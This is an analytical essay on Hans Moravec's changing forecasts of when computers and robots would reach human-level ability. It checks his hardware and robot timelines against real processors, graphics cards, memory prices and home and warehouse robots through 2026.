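Over thirty years, Moravec gave dates ranging from the 1980s to the early 2050s for human-level machines. He made three kinds of forecast: when a supercomputer would have the computing power of a human brain, when a cheap computer would have it, and when a robot would behave at a human level. Much of the confusion about his record comes from mixing them up.

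The table lists the main forecasts. Where Moravec gave only a number of years, the date here counts from the year of publication.

| Published | Human-level power in a supercomputer | Human-level power in a cheap computer | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | Within ten years, for billions of dollars | | Human perhaps in the 1980s |
| About 1980 | About 2000 | | |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | Before 2010 | By 2030 | Human about 2028 to 2038 |
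| 1991 | | Before about 2040 | Lizard 2000–2010, mouse 2010–2020, monkey 2020–2030, human 2030–2040 |
| 1998 paper | About 2008 | 2020s | Human before 2050 |
| 1998–99, *Robot* | | About 2030 | Lizard 2010, mouse 2020, monkey 2030, human 2040 |
| 1999, *Scientific American* | | 2029–2039 | Lizard 2010, human 2040 |
| October 2000 talk | | | Lizard 2020, larger mammals 2030, human by 2050 |
| December 2000 essay | | 2020–2030 | Lizard 2010 |
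| 2003 | | 2023–2033 | Lizard 2020, mouse by 2033, monkey by 2043, human by 2053 |
| 2008 update | | 2028–2038 | Lizard 2010, human 2040 |

The 1999 article gives no dates for the mouse and monkey robots. The dates for *Robot* follow from its preface (*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*), in which Moravec (1998) expected universal robots by 2010 and allowed a decade for each generation. Two early readers understood the book the same way. Greg Burch, a lawyer, reported that its four generations ran up to 2040, when human-level machines would arrive. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review for mathematicians, Case (2000) described intervals of perhaps ten years.

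### An Apollo programme for AI

Moravec's forecast of the 1970s was as much a proposal as a prediction. He believed that AI needed a million times the power of the computers it was using, and that the gap "could be closed in ten years". He later explained that in 1974 he had charted the price of a transistor, which fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel was by then making a whole computer on a chip, and a million of these chips wired together could do a trillion operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could develop the software on it as it grew.

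The science fiction magazine *Analog* bought a version of Moravec's argument in 1978. In it, he reacted against the pessimism of the time by calling for billions of dollars to produce possibly one humanlike machine. Twenty years later, he described that demand as implausible.

By about 1980 it was clear that nobody would fund an Apollo programme for AI. Moravec still thought that an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, because AI laboratories were buying ever cheaper machines. By Moravec's account, they went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later.

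Both early forecasts depended on someone spending the money. Nobody did, so the dates passed without anyone finding out whether a trillion operations a second would have been enough.

From *Mind Children* onwards, Moravec tied the arrival of human-level machines to cheap hardware. He saw no point in using a $20 million supercomputer to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. In 1998 he reckoned that such machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He applied the same reasoning to simpler robots. A robot vehicle's computer could at best replace a human driver, whose work he valued in 2003 at perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour.

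### The disputed forecast of 1988

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) opens with an imaginary conversation set in 1988, in which Moravec says his book *Mind Children* projects strong AI, meaning a machine with general human-level intelligence, for about 2010. Yudkowsky uses this as his first example in arguing against predicting when AI will arrive from the computing power of brains. Several commenters disputed the example.

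Gwern wrote that Moravec had predicted only that human-level computing would cost $1,000 in the 2020s, and had not committed to a timeline for turning that computing power into capable systems. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised the argument between 1988 and 1998, as his earlier prediction came to look less likely.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He quoted the sentence he took to be the source. In it, Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second, his figure for the brain, before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would reach it by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars.

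Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasting, passed on an earlier comment about the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68 of the book. The commenter took it to mean intelligent machines by 2028, not just the hardware for them. Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and thought the forty years referred to computing power in a personal computer. He also thought Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. He quoted a passage that describes the robot of "half a century" ahead, which reasons far better than a person but probably sees and moves only about as well as one.

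Moravec predicted a sufficiently powerful supercomputer for 2010 and human-level machines for sometime between 2028 and 2038. His later writing fits these dates. In 1991, he put human-level robots between 2030 and 2040. In the preface to *Robot*, he recalled that in *Mind Children* he had rescheduled humanlike performance, to arrive on personal computers "in forty years". In 2004, he noted that several supercomputers could already do more than 10 trillion operations a second, and his only comment was that they weren't available for robotics. Yudkowsky's version is closer to what Moravec thought around 1980, when he expected human competence from a supercomputer within about 20 years.

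Moravec's accounts of his 1988 forecast differ on the price of the machine. In the sentence Christiano quotes, the personal computer of 2030 costs $1,000, but in 1998 and 2004 Moravec remembered a $10,000 machine. At the pace of the 1980s, computing prices took about five years to fall tenfold, so the discrepancy shifts the date by only about five years.

### The price of computing

Moravec based his dates for cheap hardware on a chart of how much computing a fixed sum would buy. His 1998 version plots 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997 by their MIPS per $1,000. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators had improved on hand calculation a thousandfold by 1940, and computing per dollar then rose a millionfold by 1980.

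Moravec's points curve upwards on this chart, where steady doubling would be a straight line. The doubling time shrank from two years until about 1980 to 18 months in the 1980s and about a year in the late 1990s. At these rates, the time needed for a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, fell from twenty years to ten. Moravec attributed the acceleration to competition and to the use of computers to design computers. Companies needed two years to bring out a new generation of machines in the early 1980s, but less than nine months by the late 1990s.

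Moravec answered the objection that chips couldn't keep shrinking by saying that engineers had thought the same in the mid-1970s. The finest details on a chip were then about 3 micrometres across, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and engineers warned that signals would leak between the wires and that chips would overheat. Solutions already existed in research laboratories, and the industry paid to develop them once it needed them. In 1996 newspapers and magazines ran similar warnings about details of 0.1 micrometre.

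Moravec expected existing methods to last another decade and to yield chips of more than 100,000 MIPS. After that, he thought, the industry could turn to components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. Home computers would then reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. Case took the chart to give a date of about 2020, provided that Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, continued past its expected end in 2012. According to Gwern, Moravec drew several trend lines, and only the most aggressive reaches that level by 2020 or 2021.

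Many AI researchers thought a few centuries was more realistic, since fifty years of work had barely produced the equivalent of an insect. Moravec replied that the field had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for thirty of those years, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. After 1990, the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

Moravec's dates were more cautious than the trend he described. In 1999 he estimated that a personal computer was a million times too weak to match a human brain, and that closing the gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, or 20 years at one a year. His estimate of 30 or 40 years implies a doubling every 18 months to two years. In December 2000 he shortened his estimate for the same gap to two or three decades.

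| Published | Increase needed | Date if power doubles every year | Date if it doubles every two years | Moravec's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1 million times | 2019 | 2039 | 2029–2039 |
| December 2000 | 1 million times | 2020 | 2040 | 2020–2030 |
| 2003 | 100,000 times | 2020 | 2036 | 2023–2033 |
| 2008 | 10,000 times | 2021 | 2035 | 2028–2038 |

By 2008 the gap was a tenth of what it had been in 2003, yet Moravec again estimated that closing it would take 20 or 30 years. That was sensible, because growth in computing per dollar had slowed. Judging by the prices and speeds of the Apple laptops he cited in 1999 and 2008, it had doubled about every 22 months.

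### A decade for each animal

Moravec explained the ten-year intervals in *Robot* by "matching each prototype animal's brain to steadily rising computer power". Those intervals fit only the older, slower pace of doubling. On the 1999 figures, the human-level robot needs 20,000 times the power of the lizard-level one, or a little over 14 doublings. Fitting these into the thirty years from 2010 to 2040 gives one doubling every 25 months. If power had gone on doubling every year, hardware for a human-level robot would have arrived in about 2024, 14 years after the lizard's.

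The 1991 schedule also assumed that computers would improve slowly. Moravec then put the human brain at 10 million MIPS, and desktop computers ran at about 1 MIPS. He cited a thousandfold improvement every twenty years. At that rate, a ten-millionfold increase takes about 47 years, which is consistent with his statement that hardware would match the brain in less than fifty years. He expected faster progress for the first universal robots, with a thousandfold increase within a decade.

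The schedule may also explain why Moravec gave the human-level robot three times the brain's computing power in 2003. In that year's figures, each generation has 30 or 33 times the power of the one before, which is close to the 32-fold increase produced by doubling every two years for a decade. It looks as if he adjusted the levels to fit the ten-year intervals, rather than working out the intervals from what each animal's brain required.

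### Evolution at ten million times the speed

Moravec also used the fossil record to estimate when the robots would arrive. He thought that evolution had tested new designs at a roughly steady rate even while brains grew exponentially. He reasoned that a steady engineering effort should therefore be able to produce exponentially more complex robots, especially as machines took over more of the design work. If robots were retracing vertebrate evolution, he could take the spacing of the stages from the fossil record and would need only a rate for converting evolutionary time into engineering time.

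In his talk of October 2000, Moravec matched the history of robots to a series of organisms:

- **1950:** The psychologist Grey Walter's "tortoise" had two vacuum tubes, and steered towards a lighted hutch to recharge when its battery ran low. Moravec compared it to a bacterium.
- **Early 1960s:** The Johns Hopkins Beast used dozens of transistors to wander along corridors, find wall sockets and plug itself in. He compared it to a paramecium, a single-celled organism.
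- **1970:** The Stanford Cart, then following white lines, and Shakey, a robot that reasoned about large blocks, were the first mobile robots controlled by computers. He compared this advance to the appearance of animals with nervous systems.
- **1980:** The Cart crossed a room full of obstacles at the level of a slug.
- **1990:** Robots mapped corridors with sonar as well as a very small fish or a medium-sized insect might.
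- **2000:** Robots that built detailed three-dimensional maps reached the level of a guppy.

Moravec got the rate by comparing the growth of computers with that of nervous systems. He estimated that the largest nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years, while the power of robot controllers doubled every year or two. Robot controllers were therefore doubling about ten million times as fast. His comparison of computer memory with neurons gave the same rate.

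Moravec also expected ordinary computers to have 100 billion bits of memory, one for each human neuron, within about five years, but he didn't conclude that they would then think like people. The comparison gives only a rate, and any date calculated from it depends on which animal the robots of the time are assumed to match.

The preface to *Robot* supplies a starting point. Moravec rated the robots of 1998 level with our earliest chordate ancestors, the tiny forerunners of vertebrates, whose nervous systems were about as complex as an insect's. He also stated how long evolution took over each later stage. Dividing those intervals by ten million gives a different schedule from the one in the book:

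| Stage | Time evolution took | Time for robots | Date, counting from 1998 | Date in *Robot* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect level to lizard | 300 million years | 30 years | 2028 | 2010 |
| Lizard to mouse | 150 million years | 15 years | 2043 | 2020 |
| Mouse to monkey | 70 million years | 7 years | 2050 | 2030 |
| Monkey to human | 50 million years | 5 years | 2055 | 2040 |

Moravec noticed the mismatch and called his schedule "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run", a common fault in technological forecasts. He joked that a book dated 2008 would correct it. By his own intervals, however, every date in the schedule is 15 to 23 years too early. The schedule is too timid only about the pace of the last two stages, which should take less than a decade each.

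In 2003, Moravec estimated that robots would take 35 more years to get from the guppy to human level, which gives a date of 2038. That estimate depends on robots having taken only about 20 years to get from the first nervous systems to the guppy, but the milestones in his talk date those two points to 1970 and 2000. If that stretch took 30 years, the rest should take more than 50, and human-level robots would arrive in the mid-2050s.

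The evolutionary argument's figure of ten million comes from the growth of computers, so the argument mostly repeats the hardware trend on a different scale and isn't an independent check on the price curve. The 2003 version does refer to what robots could do, but Moravec called a robot guppylike largely because its computer had the 1,000 MIPS he had assigned to a guppy.

### The lizard robot's moving date

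Moravec expected the first universal robot in 2010, a date that neither extrapolation explains. The best desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS in 1999, and at one doubling a year they would have reached the lizard's 5,000 MIPS in less than three years. He expected the robot later than that because an industry had to develop first, with each product earning the money and experience needed for the next.

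Moravec had hoped for something similar in 1988, when several small companies were making robots for cleaning and security work. Those robots failed to attract customers, and the companies folded. In 1998 he announced a new plan, adding "this time for sure!" Factory vehicles would be equipped with a sense of space by about 2000, followed by small home vacuum cleaners by 2005 and universal robots by 2010.

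Moravec's dates soon moved later. The slides for his October 2000 talk put a large industrial market in 2005, the vacuum cleaner in 2010, robots with arms that could do several jobs in 2015 and universal robots in 2020. The summary of the same talk still gave dates of around 2005 for vacuum cleaners and "sometime after 2010" for universal robots. Two months later, Moravec went back to 2010 in an essay, using a sentence almost identical to one in the *Scientific American* article. In 2003 he settled on 2020. In both 1999 and 2003, he wrote that robots able to find their way reliably around unfamiliar places were less than a decade away.

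The lizard robot's computing requirement rose twentyfold, from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 20,000 in 2008. This increase accounts for only part of the delay, because it is a little over four doublings, or between four and nine years of progress at the rates Moravec used. By 2008, according to Moravec, a few high-end desktop computers had reached 50,000 MIPS, so a lack of computing power does not explain why there was still no lizard-level robot.

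The 2008 update kept the original dates of 2010 for the lizard robot and 2040 for the human one. Moravec almost certainly did not expect a universal robot within two years, since he had already moved its date to 2020 and Seegrid had sold only its first dozen load-pulling vehicles by late 2007. He probably revised the hardware figures and left the old dates in place.

Moravec last really revised his dates in a 2003 article, which gives more than one date for human-level machines. He expected personal computers to match the brain's power between 2023 and 2033, while his evolutionary comparison points to 2038. The caption to his chart predicts robots with human-scale intelligence before 2050, but the main text describes the fourth generation as "possibly available within 50 years", which could mean as late as 2053.

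## Have computers reached the levels on time?

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, can do about 105 trillion calculations a second. If one calculation counts as one instruction, that is slightly more than Moravec's 100 million MIPS for a human brain, so human-level hardware arrived in the 2020s, as he predicted in 1998. By other measures it hasn't, because a general-purpose processor costing about $1,000 still falls well short of his monkey level, and home computers have only a tiny fraction of the memory he thought a humanlike machine would need.

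### What $1,000 buys

According to Moravec, a cheap personal computer in 1990 provided 1 MIPS for $1,000. The 1999 iBook provided 500 MIPS for $1,600, or about 300 MIPS per $1,000. Computing per dollar had doubled about every 13 months, close to the one year he assumed. The table projects forward from the iBook at one doubling a year and compares the results with processors people could buy for about $1,000 or less.

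The figures for general-purpose processors come from Dhrystone, a small test program that rates a processor against the VAX-11/780, a 1977 minicomputer that counts as 1 MIPS. The figures for graphics cards are the manufacturers' stated peak rates for calculations on 32-bit numbers.

| Level | MIPS | Price curve, doubling every year | General-purpose processor | Graphics card, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
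| Insect | 10 | Already passed | About 1991 | |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2003 | 2003 | By 2006 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2007 | 2010 | By 2006 |
| Monkey | 5 million | 2013 | Not yet | 2013 |
| Human | 100 million | 2017 | Not yet | 2025, for $1,999 |

General-purpose processors stayed close to Moravec's forecast at first. AMD's Athlon XP 2500+ reached 7,500 MIPS in 2003, and Intel's Core i7-980X, which cost $999 in March 2010, reached nearly 148,000. Moravec had expected chips of more than 100,000 MIPS about a decade after 1998, so this one came about two years later than he expected. Progress then slowed, and in 2019 AMD's Ryzen 9 3950X, a $749 chip with 16 processors, reached 750,000 MIPS, less than a sixth of Moravec's figure for a monkey.

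These dates are slightly too early, because Dhrystone gives higher scores than Moravec did. A 1999 Pentium III scores about 2,000 MIPS on Dhrystone, whereas he put the fastest desktop computers at 1,000. The prices are also for the processor or card alone, while Moravec's curve was for complete computers.

Graphics cards did better. The GeForce 8800 GTX, which cost $599 in 2006, was one of the first that programmers could readily use for general calculation, and at 346,000 MIPS it was well past the mouse level. AMD's Radeon R9 290X, which cost $549, passed the monkey level in 2013, the year the curve implied. The human level came in January 2025 at $1,999, eight years later than the curve implied and at twice the price. Inflation accounts for most of the price difference, since $1,999 in 2025 was worth about $1,050 in 1999 money. In 2025 dollars, $1,000 bought an RTX 5080, which does 56 trillion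 calculations a second, a little over half the human figure.

Moravec wrote in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and a year later he moved the date to between 2029 and 2039. He never gave 2017 as his date, and his cautious dates have held up better than the curve he based them on.

### How fast prices really fell

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. The number of 32-bit calculations per second that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the chips that AI researchers commonly used, although this may partly reflect researchers choosing better chips as their budgets grew. It doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value chip of each month.

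General-purpose processors improved even more slowly. Between the Core i7-980X and the Ryzen 9 3950X, instructions per dollar doubled about every three and a half years. At that pace, a $1,000 processor will reach the monkey level in the late 2020s and the human level in the 2040s.

Doubling every year, Moravec's rate, would have multiplied computing power by 67 million from 1999 to 2025, while doubling every 2.46 years would have multiplied it by about 1,500. If his rate had held, $1,000 in 2025 would have bought enough computing for about 200 human brains.

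The slowdown came partly because processors stopped getting much faster at doing one thing after another. The Pentium III of 1999 ran at 600 million ticks a second, the Pentium 4 of 2003 at 3.2 billion, and the Ryzen of 2019 at only 4.6 billion. Most of the later gain came from putting several processors on one chip and getting each to do more per tick, which helps a program only if programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time.

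Computing prices have fallen faster since AI became a large business. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips, adjusted for inflation, doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025. But it barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Even this faster rate only matched the one Moravec expected to last for decades.

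### Why the unit matters

The file-compression program 7-Zip includes a speed test that also gives its results in MIPS. On this test the Ryzen 9 5950X, the 2020 successor to the 3950X with the same number of cores, scores only about 131,000 when compressing. By this measure, a processor for under $1,000 reached the mouse level around 2020, ten years later than by Dhrystone. The highest score in HWBOT's *7-Zip* rankings, from May 2026, is 1.5 million MIPS, less than a third of the monkey level.

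Much of the disagreement between Dhrystone and 7-Zip scores comes from memory. Dhrystone is small enough to fit in the fast memory inside the processor, while 7-Zip, which compresses files, repeatedly waits for data from outside. Sandberg warned in 1998, in the exchange that began with Hanson, that MIPS depend heavily on the choice of test and the design of the processor. Moravec replied that he used MIPS as a convenient common notation. He converted scores from several standard sets of tests, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. Dhrystone and 7-Zip now differ by a factor of nearly six on similar chips.

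Graphics chips also raise the question of how precise a calculation has to be. Moravec's example of an instruction was adding two ten-digit numbers. A 32-bit whole number can go up to about four billion, which has ten digits. The 32-bit format on graphics chips also allows decimals, but keeps only about seven digits. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this format to compare chips of different ages, but notes that newer ones are often faster in less precise formats. A 16-bit number keeps about three digits, an 8-bit number has 256 possible values and a 4-bit number has 16. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip.

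Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, which went on sale in 2018 from $999, does 13 trillion 32-bit calculations a second, or about 108 trillion 16-bit ones. By the 16-bit figure, computers reached the human level only a year after the date on Moravec's curve. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, treats the speed gained from such formats as an addition to the steady improvement in chips.

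Data-centre chips cost far more for the same work. According to Epoch AI, $1,000 spent on them in early 2023 bought an average of about 70 trillion 8-bit calculations a second. That average passed 100 trillion around the start of 2025 and reached 175 trillion by the end of that year.

There is a reasonable case for counting low-precision calculations, because the retina calibration rests on finding edges in video pictures, and a program doesn't need ten digits to compare the brightness of two points. But the circuits that handle short numbers so quickly do little except multiply and add large grids of them, and an ordinary program does many other things. When Jack Gibson of IBM worked out a typical mix of instructions in 1959, mainly from scientific programs, only about a fifth were arithmetic. Nearly a third moved data to or from memory, and a sixth chose which instruction to carry out next.

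How a graphics chip's calculations compare with the instructions in Gibson's mix depends on the program. One calculation may do the work of several of Moravec's instructions, since the chip can fetch a block of data and apply the same step to all of it. Programs that make many decisions benefit much less. The 32-bit count is probably the fairest single measure, because it uses numbers of about the size Moravec had in mind and circuits that can run many kinds of program. By that count, he was only just right about the 2020s, and the chip that reached the level was one he hadn't been counting on.

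### Clemmensen's special chips

In 1998 Clemmensen suggested that cheap reprogrammable chips could give a desktop computer the power of Deep Blue, which would have brought the date forward. Moravec cited graphics hardware as an example of special chips that helped, but thought the advantage "may be fleeting". Motorola was leaving the market for hardware modems because an ordinary computer of a few hundred MIPS could now do the same job in software. Clemmensen answered that hardware designers move on to harder tasks, such as the faster modems of the day.

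Moravec had good reason to be doubtful. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at the company that made the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of tiny processors, and tried to run his robot mapping program on one with 4,096 of them. He arranged the program in half a dozen ways but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors spent so much time passing data to one another. His desktop workstation gave him 20 MIPS without any such rearranging.

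The advantage of graphics chips has lasted. In 2006 the GeForce 8800 GTX performed about seven times as many calculations a second as the best $999 processor performed instructions. By 2020 a $699 graphics card, the RTX 3080, led the Ryzen 9 3950X by a factor of about 40. Clemmensen was wrong about which chips would matter but right that special hardware would affect the calculation. Moravec's trouble with the Connection Machine is still a good reason for caution about peak speeds, because a program reaches them only if its work suits the chip.

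### The missing memory

Moravec forecast memory as well as speed. In his reply to Hanson he wrote that human intuition "requires Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". At his ratio of one megabyte per MIPS, the levels need these amounts:

| Level | Memory needed | A computer with about that much |
|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10 megabytes | A good personal computer of the mid-1990s |
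| Lizard | 5 gigabytes | A cheap laptop of the 2010s |
| Mouse | 100 gigabytes | An expensive desktop computer of the 2020s |
| Monkey | 5 terabytes | A large server |
| Human | 100 terabytes | A room of servers |

The RTX 5090, which reaches the human level in speed, has 32 gigabytes of memory. That is about a three-thousandth of what Moravec's ratio requires at that level, and less than a third of what it requires for a mouse.

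Moravec's own examples had too little memory for their speed. Apple sold the 1999 iBook with 32 megabytes, a sixteenth of what a 500-MIPS machine should have had. The $1,099 MacBook he cited in 2008 had one gigabyte for its 10,000 MIPS, a tenth of what it should have had. He had observed that new models tend to have this imbalance, and he expected customers to correct it by considering whether their next dollar was better spent on speed or memory.

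In 2025 Apple's $999 laptop came with 16 gigabytes of memory. Memory at about that price had doubled only four times since 2008, from 1 gigabyte. At that rate a $1,000 laptop would have 100 terabytes in about 2080. Moravec had also expected memory chips with tens of billions of bits by about 2008, but the chips in ordinary computers' working memory still held 16 billion in the early 2020s.

Prices have lately risen instead of falling. In 2026 Nvidia raised the price of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work, from $3,999 to $4,699 because memory was scarce (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia DGX Spark gets $700 price hike as memory shortages bite*).

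Four or five of the largest disks could store 100 terabytes more cheaply. But reading all of a large hard disk takes about a day, while a computer with Moravec's ratio can go through its whole memory in about a second.

How much the memory shortage matters is uncertain, because Moravec's allowance of one byte per brain synapse was a convenient guess. He also allowed for exceptions, such as video processors and the controllers of fast aircraft, which have many MIPS for each megabyte because they have to react faster than people do. A graphics chip is a video processor, so he might have expected it to have little memory for its speed. By his reasoning, it would be better suited to seeing and moving than to storing what a person learns in a lifetime.

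### A computer to put inside a robot

A robot's computer has to be small and run on limited power, so a desktop graphics card is a generous test of the forecast. In August 2025 Nvidia began selling Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoid and other robots. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, describes the larger version, the T5000, as having 14 general-purpose processors, a Blackwell graphics chip and 128 gigabytes of memory, and using at most 130 watts. The specifications put it at several of Moravec's levels at once:

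| What is counted | Amount | Level reached |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose instructions | About 360,000 MIPS | Mouse |
| 32-bit calculations | 8 million MIPS | Monkey |
| 8-bit calculations | 517 million MIPS | Human, five times over |
| 4-bit calculations | 1,035 million MIPS | Human, ten times over |
| 4-bit calculations, skipping zeros | 2,070 million MIPS | Human, twenty times over |
| Memory | 128,000 megabytes | Mouse |

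The figure for general-purpose instructions assumes that each processor completes ten Dhrystone instructions per tick, as other recent designs do. The 32-bit figure comes from the graphics chip's 2,560 small processors, each doing two calculations per tick at 1.57 billion ticks a second. The largest figure, Nvidia's advertised 2,070 trillion calculations a second, applies only to programs in which half the numbers in certain places are zero. The chip can skip those zeros, but the figure includes the skipped calculations.

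By the 32-bit count, the T5000 is at Moravec's monkey level in speed but at his mouse level in memory. In *Robot*, Moravec scheduled the monkey-level machine for 2030, so hardware fast enough for it arrived about five years early.

The T5000 can read its whole memory in about half a second, close to the one second that Moravec thought natural. But its 8-bit circuits can do about 1,900 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte, so they can work at full speed only if the program uses each number many times before fetching another.

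The T5000 costs more than the $1,000 that Moravec had in mind for a humanlike machine's "brain". It cost $2,999 at launch, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available*. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reports that in July 2026 Nvidia raised the price to $4,999 for buyers of 1,000 or more, without changing the hardware. Each $1,000 now buys 1.6 million MIPS in 32-bit calculations, down from 2.7 million.

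The newest computers in the family, the T3000 and T2000, are smaller. NVIDIA announced them in July 2026 and plans to sell them from early 2027. Deepu Talla, who runs its robotics business, said many customers didn't need the T5000's full speed and wanted a more compact computer that used less power, according to 郑 (2026), in *英伟达发布多款物理AI产品，两款机器人计算模组明年上市*. Expensive memory was another reason for the smaller models. The T3000 has 32 gigabytes of memory and the T2000 has 16.

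Nvidia rates the T2000 at 400 trillion 4-bit calculations a second. If its 8-bit rate is a quarter of that, as on the T5000, it does 100 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, which is Moravec's figure for a human brain. But its memory is about three times what his ratio of memory to speed gives for a lizard.

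## Have robots reached the levels on time?

Nobody yet sells a robot that can do almost any simple chore, which was Moravec's test for the lizard-level machine. He first expected one by 2010, and later by 2020. In late 2026, one of the leading home robots finished little more than half of its chores in unfamiliar houses, and a person remotely operated another for most of its work. The later generations are harder to assess because researchers developed their abilities separately and in a different order than he predicted.

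The table gives each generation's test in Moravec's terms. The first date is from the schedule in *Robot*, and the second is the latest date he gave in 2003.

| Generation | Due | Test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2010, later 2020 | Does almost any simple chore | Not met |
| Mouse | 2020, later 2033 | Learns from its own successes and failures | Robots learn single tasks this way, but no general household robot does |
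| Monkey | 2030, later 2043 | Learns by rehearsing in simulation | Common in training, but robots still fail at most kitchen chores |
| Human | 2040, later 2053 | Abstracts, generalises and outperforms people at everything | Reasoning is far ahead of schedule, in programs without bodies |

### Six months without a serious mistake

Moravec had a separate test for whether a business would pay for a robot, which was that it had to work for at least six months before a problem took it out of service. Customers routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, wandered off, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs. They forgave a robot that had lasted six months.

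The robots that succeeded followed prepared routes. In his 2003 article, Moravec counted about 100,000 self-guided vehicles in industry, ten times the number he gave in his *Scientific American* article. The most successful robot outside factories was the Bell & Howell Mailmobile, which carried office mail along an invisible line of fluorescent paint. About 3,000 had sold since the late 1970s. In the 1980s, several small companies made robots that navigated more freely, but these often cost more than $50,000 and needed experts to install them. None of these companies sold more than a few dozen in a decade.

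The test would be hard for a household robot to pass. A robot that does ten chores a day does about 1,800 in six months, so to fail only once in that time, it must succeed at more than 99.9 per cent of them. Many failures, such as a badly folded towel, are harmless, and an owner may tolerate them.

### Dustbots and tuggers

In 1998 Moravec described the home robot he expected to come first, a vacuum cleaner he called the Dustbot. It would have three small video cameras on each of its four sides and a 1,000-MIPS computer. About once a second it would measure the distance to several thousand points and add them to a three-dimensional map. A new Dustbot would memorise the house and ask its owner how often to clean each room. It would empty itself and recharge at a docking station, or use an optional arm to plug itself into a nearby socket. Moravec thought its spatial awareness would keep it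 working and out of trouble "for years at a stretch".

The Roomba, which iRobot launched in 2002 for about $200, had no map. Moravec called it "a simple beast" that moves randomly, senses only what is right next to it and can get trapped in clutter. People still bought millions of them. The six-month test matters less in homes than in factories because an owner can free a stuck vacuum cleaner in a moment, whereas a stuck security robot leaves a warehouse unguarded.

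In his slides of October 2000, Moravec predicted vacuum cleaners with maps for 2010, and they arrived at roughly that time. Neato's XV-11, which went on sale in 2010, scanned rooms with a spinning laser and cleaned in straight rows, but its owner had to empty it. In 2018, iRobot's Roomba i7+ combined a lasting map of the house with a dock that emptied the dust, eight years after the date in the slides and thirteen years after Moravec's first date of 2005.

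Current models have most of the Dustbot's features but still need human help. For *Roborock Qrevo 2 Pro Review*, Davis (2026) spent several days with an $800 machine that empties its own dust and washes its own mop pads. He liked it, but he had to pull USB cables and socks out of it and adjust its map to stop it mopping part of a rug. Moravec was more satisfied with his own Roborock, the latest of several robot vacuum cleaners in the family. Huxiu reports that he told his interviewer in 2026 that it was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

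Moravec expected vacuum cleaners to lead to cleaning robots with arms, then to larger machines that could do several jobs. Manufacturers are now trying this. *This Robot Vacuum Has a Brush and Mop Pad* (Davis, 2026) reports that the $1,300 Mova V70 Ultra Complete can climb two short steps and extend its mop pad 6.7 inches from its body. In 2025 Roborock began selling a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that picks up socks. TechRadar's *I grilled the biggest robot vacuum brands about what's next for robovacs* describes plans for more limbs and eventually for humanoid helpers. Moravec expected robots with arms that run several programs in 2015, so this step, which has only just begun, is about ten years late.

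Moravec's own company, Seegrid, did better with a narrower job in warehouses. In 2003 he expected its first product, a light cart called the SG-100, in about a year. A customer would push the cart through the building once, stopping to name the important places, and it would then drive itself to any of them. Seegrid's first dozen robots, sold by late 2007, were instead "tuggers" that pull loads around factories and warehouses.

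A tugger also learned its route from a single walk-through with a person. It had four wide-angle stereoscopic cameras on a mast and captured about one view a second. From each view, its program picked a few thousand distinctive patches, estimated their positions in three dimensions, and built a map of a 30-metre-wide "tunnel" around the route. On later trips, it compared new views with the map. Because it compared thousands of patches at once, it could cope with changes in lighting or moved objects.

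The tugger's processors ran at about 5,000 MIPS, Moravec's 1999 figure for a lizard. It could follow a route it had been shown, but it could not pick anything up. Part of the reason for these limits is that seeing in three dimensions took far more computing than detecting edges. At 5 billion instructions per view and, say, 3,000 patches, the tugger could spend more than a million instructions on each patch, compared with the 100 that Moravec allowed for each detection in the retina. Seegrid later added trucks that lift and set down pallets.

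Most warehouse robots still do not need a lizard's abilities. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, and many of its machines navigate by reading coded stickers on the floor. Robots that depended on bar codes were at Moravec's insect level. A company that owns the building can put down stickers, which is often cheaper than buying robots that can navigate without them.

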